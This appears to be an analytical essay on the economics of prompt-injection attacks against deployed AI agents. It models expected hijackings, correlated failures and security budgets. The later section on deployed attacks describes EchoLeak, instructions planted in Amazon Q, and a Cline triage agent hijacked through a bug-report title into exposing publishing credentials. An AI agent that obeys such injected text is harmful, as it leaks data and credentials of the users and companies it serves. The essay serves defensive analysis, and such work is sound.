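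Adversarial training can therefore avoid severely damaging an agent's work, at least with better training data than StruQ and SecAlign used. Recent commercial models also suggest this, since they resist more injections than their predecessors while doing more difficult work as agents. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this improvement comes from adversarial training. Falling injection success rates can also mislead, as Gemini's 18% did, if the test reuses old attacks or relies on a weak attacker. Claude Opus 5, for example, did much worse against the stronger of Anthropic's two coding attackers.

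### Measuring transfer

Whether more adversarial training is worth the money depends on how many undiscovered attacks each repair stops. Suppose an attacker finds one working injection in every 100 tries. A repair that stops only known attacks barely lengthens this search, while one that also stops half of the undiscovered attacks doubles it to 200 tries. Twenty repairs that each stop 10% of the attacks that still work make the search about eight times as long, but if each stops only 0.1%, the search becomes just 2% longer. The carry-over between disguises made a similar difference in Wu and colleagues' game.

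A developer can estimate this share by keeping some attacks out of training. Google held back a tool, and Paulus and colleagues tested their models with attackers not used in training. A stricter test would hold back a tool, a family of attacks and an attacking program together, then let that program adapt to the trained model. It should also include harmless messages that resemble attacks, because a model that refuses those has generalised wrongly.

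The number of tries an attack needs is as important as its final success rate. TAP took 4,320 queries to find its best calendar injection against Gemini 2.0 and only 2,160 against Gemini 2.5, so the training had not increased the number of queries this attack needed. When further training no longer makes attacks held out of training take more tries, the developer should probably spend the money on a better attacker for the next round of training, or on limiting what a hijacked agent can do.

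## Attackers' incentives and the deployment of millions of agents

The value of these defences depends on how often attackers target a company's agents and how much they gain from a successful attack. An attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt may be acceptable to one careful user, but a company running a million agents has to expect some attacks to succeed.

### A million email assistants

Suppose a company runs a million email assistants. Each reads 20 items a day from outsiders, one item in 100,000 contains a prompt injection, and 0.5% of injections succeed. The assistants then read 20 million items a day, including 200 hostile ones, and one of those succeeds. The expected number of hijacked agents per day is

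N × k × h × p,

where N is the number of agents, k the number of outside items each one reads per day, h the hostile share of those items and p the success rate per hostile item. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Hijacked agents on average |
|---|---|
| None | 1 a day |
| 2 billion agents | 2,000 a day |
| 200 outside items per agent per day | 10 a day |
| One hostile item in 1,000 | 100 a day |
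| One hostile item in 10 million | 1 every 100 days |
| Success rate of 8.5% | 17 a day |
| Success rate of 0.05% | 1 every 10 days |

Two billion is close to the upper estimate that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports for the number of agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The success rates of 0.5% and 8.5% are the lowest and highest in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The hostile share is the least certain number, and attackers choose it. If injections become more profitable, attackers will send more of them. A developer who cuts the success rate by 90% may reduce hijacked agents by more than 90%, because some attackers will give up.

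If each hijacking costs $1,000, hijackings of the company's agents cost $365,000 a year, or about 37 cents per agent. Judged by that average, a safeguard that costs each user a dollar a year in wasted time is not worth having, but the average doesn't show how bad a single day can be.

### When every copy has the same weakness

If agents fail independently, many will rarely be hijacked on the same day. With an average of one hijacked agent a day, five or more should be hijacked on the same day about once every nine months, and ten or more about once every 25,000 years.

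However, a million assistants that run on one model are nearly copies of each other. Suppose all 200 hostile emails sent each day contain the same text, and one text in 200 works on every copy while the others never work. On most days the attacker hijacks no agents, but about twice a year he hijacks 200 at once. The average is still one hijacked agent a day, but the worst day of a typical year rises from about five to 200.

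Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between two agents' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If n agents each receive a hostile item, the standard deviation of the number that fail (roughly, how far a typical day is from the average) is

n × √( p(1 − p) × (r + (1 − r)/n) ).

The table uses a success rate of 0.5%.

| Correlation | 200 hostile items a day (average 1 failure) | 20,000 hostile items a day (average 100 failures) |
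|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 446 |
| 1 | 14 | 1,411 |

If failures are independent, a hundredfold increase in scale cuts the standard deviation of the daily total from 100% of the average to 10%, which makes the total much more predictable. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes nearly all of this benefit. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for a fleet of agents that share one model: the average loss in the worst cases stays above a floor however large the fleet grows. They work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. They chose their numbers for illustration, so the result does not show how high the floor is for any real fleet.

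Copies of a model do not always fail together, because their users make different requests and the models choose words partly at random. When they do fail together, the average number of hijacked agents stays the same only if attackers ignore their own results. An attacker who discovers that a text works will send it to as many agents as possible. If it reaches 1% of a million assistants before the company blocks it, the attacker hijacks up to 10,000 of them.

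A company could reduce the correlation by using several models, but this may raise the average attack success rate. If attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against half the assistants and 8.5% of the time against the other half, which ran on a different model, the overall rate would be 4.5%, nine times the rate with the better model alone. The strongest attacks in the Arena often worked on other models too. Using a single model also has advantages for the defender, since one repair protects every copy and an attack on 200 agents in a day is easier to notice than 200 separate attacks spread over months.

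### Why most weak targets escape harm

All these figures assume that attackers find it worthwhile to send injections, but there is a strong argument that most will not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013; first presented in 2011) begins with a puzzle about ordinary internet users. In one survey, 90% of people reused a password across accounts, yet estimates cited in the paper suggest that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year. If attackers always found each person's weakest point, nearly everyone would be a victim.

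Their explanation is that a thief who attacks the general public has to make a profit on average. Let pᵢ be the chance that user i falls for an attack, Gᵢ what the thief gains from that user, s the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, and C the cost of attacking everyone. The attack is profitable only if

(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ > C.

Each user who takes more care lowers the sum. The thief therefore faces something like a total-effort defence, even though many users would be easy to rob. A careless user is safe as long as enough others are careful, which is another case of free riding. The bank's fraud checks follow the best-shot rule, because any one of them can stop the transfer.

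For example, thieves may earn very little by trying dogs' names as bank passwords, even though such passwords look insecure. Suppose 1% of customers use their dog's name, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these facts are independent, a thief gets into one account per million people investigated. If 100 thieves use the same trick, they reach the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each thief then earns an average of $1 per million people investigated, or a ten-thousandth of a cent per person.

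Attackers who break in may still earn little. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank cannot recover. A mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Herley also cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

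An attacker who must spend effort on each victim also has to find the right victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else, and such signs are rare. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a targeted attack is profitable only when value is visible and concentrated in a few people.

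This argument explains why an assistant with a known weakness may go years without harm. It does not cover spies, saboteurs or people with a grudge, whom Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude. A competitor who wants one company's profit forecast already knows whom to attack and can keep trying while the forecast is still valuable.

### How agents differ from careless people

The argument also relies on people being careless in different ways. One person uses a dog's name as a password and another uses a birthday, so a thief needs a separate attack for each habit, and each habit may be too rare for an attack on it to be profitable. A million copies of one model have the same habits, so the thief has to find a working injection only once, and the cost of finding it does not depend on how many agents there are.

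Growth alone can therefore make a product worth attacking. Suppose it costs $5,000 to find an injection that works on a certain assistant, and the attacker earns an average of 2 cents for each assistant that receives it. With 100,000 assistants in use, the attack would earn $2,000, less than it cost. With a million, it would earn $20,000, a profit of $15,000. Nagaraj and Lee find the same effect in their model when the attacker's revenue grows in proportion to the number of deployed agents and the cost of the attack stays fixed.

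A hijacked agent can also do work that used to make an attack too expensive. In the example of the dog's name, the thief had trouble automating the search for the right bank and username. An email assistant can search the mailbox for both, and the victim pays for the computation. The assistant can also look for unpaid invoices or write to a colleague in the user's style. Herley classed attacks of this kind as impossible to scale because they require knowledge of each victim.

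Thieves who target agents still face some of the obstacles they face when they target people. A fraudulent transfer is as easy to reverse when an agent makes it as when a person does, and the thief still needs an account to receive the money. If many thieves use the same prompt injection, they have to share the proceeds, and the provider is more likely to notice the attack.

### What happens as attacks get cheaper

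Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models will change which attacks make money. In their simple model, as lucavauda summarises it in *Failure got cheap*, an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. When that cost is high, only widely used software is worth attacking. If it falls from $50,000 to $500, a program with 1,000 users can be worth attacking even if each victim brings in only $5.

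The same paper considers what thieves can do once they get in. The researchers had a language model read the emails of employees at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, it found material suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair. Previously, someone had to read each stolen mailbox to find out whether it was worth anything, so this result challenges what had seemed the strongest part of Florêncio and Herley's argument.

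Suppose a campaign gets into 50 mailboxes, and five of them each contain something worth $200 to the thief, for a total of $1,000. If a person has to spend an hour searching each mailbox at $25 an hour, the search costs $1,250 and the thief loses money. If a model can search each mailbox for $10, the search costs $500.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the search would cost about $38 a year later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier work that found a 24-fold fall on one mathematics test but only a 3-fold fall on another. Even a 5-fold fall would cut the cost of the search to $100 in a year. By either estimate, reading stolen mail is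 a minor expense after a year or two. Further price cuts then matter less than the cost of finding a working injection and getting the money out.

These estimates may not apply directly to the cost of finding injections. They come from five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and they measure the price of a fixed level of performance (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), but an attacker needs more ability when the target improves. For example, in Google's tests on Gemini 4 Argon, the attack failed completely when it ran on older models, which would have been cheaper.

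Lower prices also help defenders. Screening all 20 million outside items at a hundredth of a cent each would cost the company $2,000 a day. If one attack a day would otherwise succeed and cause $1,000 of damage, a filter that stopped 90% of these attacks would save an average of only $900 a day. After a 13-fold price cut, the same screening would cost about $154 a day, well below the savings. Cheaper AI thus helps defenders most where they have to examine huge numbers of harmless messages, provided that attackers do not find a way past the filter.

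The first evidence on attackers' behaviour comes from ordinary hacking. In early November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that companies were finding far more vulnerabilities in their software, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Florêncio and Herley would predict this, since a weakness is useless to an attacker who cannot profit from it. Stewart reported in October that Epoch AI's data also showed cyber incidents flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June.

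Three weeks later, however, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre attributed lower costs largely to hacking software that runs on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. The attackers were faster and more persistent, although none of the weaknesses they used were new. Persistence matters because much of the protection Florêncio and Herley describe comes from thieves giving up. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), the centre expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

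### Attacks on agents in use

Those reports concern people who use AI to break into computers. There are far fewer public reports of prompt injection against deployed agents, and most describe demonstrations. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak company data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. The injections that users posted soon after OpenAI released its Atlas browser were also demonstrations.

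In July 2025, someone inserted instructions to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. Amazon said the instructions had not affected any customer's resources. The attacker sabotaged the product itself rather than placing an injection in an email, but the agent would have received the malicious text in much the same way.

A case from February 2026 is closer to an ordinary prompt injection. The company behind Cline, a coding agent, used another AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in the title of a report could hijack the sorting agent and expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Soon afterwards, an unknown person used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. Users downloaded this version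 about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was online. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the attacker did not use the access to thousands of computers for anything obviously profitable.

These cases prove that injections can work outside the laboratory, and the last one shows how a single hijacked agent can reach thousands of people through the software it helps to maintain. We cannot tell from them how common such attacks are. Estimating the hostile share in the example above would require counting the injections among all the items that agents read, which only large providers can do. A lack of reported losses is weak evidence of safety, because a good injection leaves the user with a normal-looking answer.

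Estimates of total losses deserve equal caution. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs businesses $945 billion a year. Herley argues that widely quoted figures of this sort have rested on bad statistics and been wrong by orders of magnitude. A company that bases its security budget on such a figure could spend far too much.

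### How much to spend

The best-known rule for a security budget comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published it in 2002. A system has an initial chance v of suffering a breach, and a breach costs L. Spending z on security lowers the chance to S(z, v), with diminishing returns. The defender picks the z that minimises

L × S(z, v) + z.

For a broad class of functions S, the best z is at most 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss vL. The company with a million assistants expects to lose $365,000 a year, so by this rule it should spend at most about $134,000 a year on reducing the chance of hijacking, and possibly much less.

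Gordon and Loeb's attackers do not react to what the defender does. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who sees how vulnerable the system is and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and the first success brings the attacker G. The attacker makes no attempts at all if

s ≤ 1 − exp(−c/G).

In their illustration, scaled up to dollars, a breach costs the company $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. If the company spends nothing on defense, an attempt succeeds 75% of the time. Otherwise, the success rate is 75% divided by one plus the number of $10,000 increments the company spends, so spending $10,000 cuts the rate to 37.5% and spending $20,000 cuts it to 25%. The table compares three budgets.

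| The company's spending | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | $92,800 |
| $17,400 (best by Gordon and Loeb's method) | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | $86,100 |
| $68,800 (enough to deter the attacker) | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $68,800 |

Using Gordon and Loeb's method, the company would spend $17,400 and expect a 27% chance of a breach, but the attacker responds to the lower success rate by trying about twice as often. The company does best by spending four times as much, which deters the attacker completely. This larger amount is 92% of the $75,000 expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's method, well above their limit of 37%.

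Ebel and Mitra find that the best budget is generally much larger than the older rule's. It can also jump when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly, because the company switches from reducing the damage to deterring the attack. Their model assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker knows the success rate. Many repeated attempts against agents fail for the same reason, so the attacker may gain less from persistence than in the model.

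Deterrence is also harder when attempts are cheap. To deter a thief who pays 6 cents per attempt to steal a profit forecast worth $100,000, a company has to keep the success rate below one in 1.7 million. No current model comes close to this on its own. The company can do much more to deter the thief by reducing what the thief could gain.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, reaches a similar conclusion about budgets in a model where attackers invest in AI that weakens the defender's AI. Bono also argues, without a formal derivation, that companies may spend too much on private defences and too little on sharing information about attacks. Better private defences partly divert the attacker to another company, as in the weakest-target game. Each company has too little reason to share information because the benefits go to everyone. In Bono's model, adding routes into a defender's systems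 no longer favours the attacker if the defender can use what it learns on one route to protect all the others. A large model provider is well placed to do this because it sees attacks on many customers at once.

### Losses that spread to others

Agents increasingly exchange messages with agents at other companies, so one company's weak defence can harm its partners. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described this problem in their 2003 paper *Interdependent Security*, using airlines as an example. An airline can inspect every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

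In their model, an unprotected company suffers a direct attack with probability p, and an unprotected partner passes an attack on to it with probability q. Either attack causes a loss of L, which the company can suffer only once. Protection costs c and stops only direct attacks. If the partner is protected, buying protection is worthwhile when c < pL. If the partner is unprotected, it is worthwhile only when c < p(1 − q)L, because the company may suffer the same loss through the partner anyway.

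Suppose two companies each face a 20% direct risk of losing $100,000 and a 10% risk of the same loss through the other company if it is unprotected. Protection costs $19,000 and removes only the direct risk. Each company pays $19,000 if both buy protection and expects to lose $28,000 if neither does. But a company that buys protection when its partner doesn't has an expected cost of $29,000, including the $10,000 it still expects to lose through the partner. Both may therefore stay unprotected, even though both would be better off protected. The incentive to buy protection weakens as the number of unprotected partners grows. Protection is worth $20,000 to a company with no unprotected partners, but only about $2,400 to a company with 20.

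This situation closely resembles the weakest-link model, except that carelessness by others reduces the value of a company's own protection without destroying it. Unlike an airline, a company using agents can lower q by treating messages from a partner's agent as untrusted and restricting them as it would a stranger's email.

Liability would solve the problem in the example. If an unprotected company had to pay for the damage it passed on, a protected company would recover any loss that came through its partner. A company's total cost would be $19,000 with protection and $28,000 without, so it would buy protection whatever its partner did. Liability requires tracing the attack back to the right company, which is difficult when several agents have passed on and reworded the malicious text.

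With a shared standard, no one has to trace each attack. Companies could refuse to connect their agents to any partner that has not passed an inspection, or a regulator could fine companies that fall short. In the example, a fine of just over $1,000 would be enough to make each company protect itself. The standard works best as a rule that an inspector can easily check, such as one requiring agents to mark outside text as untrusted when they pass it on. Requiring a model to resist 99% of injections would be much less useful, since the result depends on which attacks the inspector tries.

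Nagaraj and Lee also find that companies in a connected group underinvest in prevention, and that the shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread. They argue that monitoring can't reduce the risk of irreversible harm, but this assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action before it happens. A rule that holds a payment until the user approves it can do this, so their conclusion applies to alarms that go off after the action, not to every human check.

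### Permissions, tasks and limits

A company that deploys agents cannot control the price of an attack or the number of criminals, but it can limit the prize for a successful attack. Ebel and Mitra's condition gives the largest prize at which an attack is unprofitable from the first attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | Largest prize if an attempt costs 6 cents | Largest prize if an attempt costs $1 |
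|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | $0.68 | $11 |
| 0.5% | $12 | $200 |
| 0.05% | $120 | $2,000 |

An attempt might cost the attacker $1 if the provider blocks senders quickly and the attacker has to keep replacing them. The limits are less strict than they look because they apply to what the thief gains after the difficulties of turning access into money, which can be far less than what the victim loses. They also apply to an attacker who works on one target at a time. If one injection works on thousands of agents, the thief can add up many small gains, so the company needs a limit for the whole fleet as well as for each agent.

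Limits on each agent greatly reduce the losses on the worst day. If 200 assistants fail on the same day and each can open $10,000 worth of documents, the loss is $2 million. If each can open only $100 worth without further permission, the loss is $20,000. The company could also set limits across the fleet, pausing an unusual action once a certain number of agents have taken it. A limit on how many agents may pay the same new account should be especially effective, because bank accounts that can receive stolen money are harder for an attacker to replace than the wording of an email or the address that receives stolen data.

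The tasks a company gives an agent matter as much as the limits it sets. An agent that sorts newsletters may read 100 outside items a day, but if it can only move them between folders, a successful attack is worth almost nothing to the attacker. An agent that pays invoices may read only five a day, but a successful attack through any of them could cost the company $5,000, so criminals have more reason to send false ones. If one invoice in 1,000 contains an injection and 0.5% of those injections succeed, a company whose agent handles 1,250 invoices a year loses about $31 a year on average.

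Asking an employee to approve every invoice would cost about $104 a year, at ten seconds per invoice and $30 an hour. If the agent asks only when the payee is new or the bank details have changed, which might be one payment in 20, the cost falls to about $5, and the employee is more likely to read each request properly. This rule should still stop most of the same attacks, because a thief who wants the money usually has to change the payee or the bank details.

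These averages suit an ordinary employee's agent. An agent that works for a chief executive or handles a takeover bid is a visible, valuable target, and an attacker may be willing to make thousands of attempts against it. For such agents, the company should assume that an injection will eventually succeed and keep outside text out of the session that can access the valuable documents, even if that restriction would waste money for everyone else.
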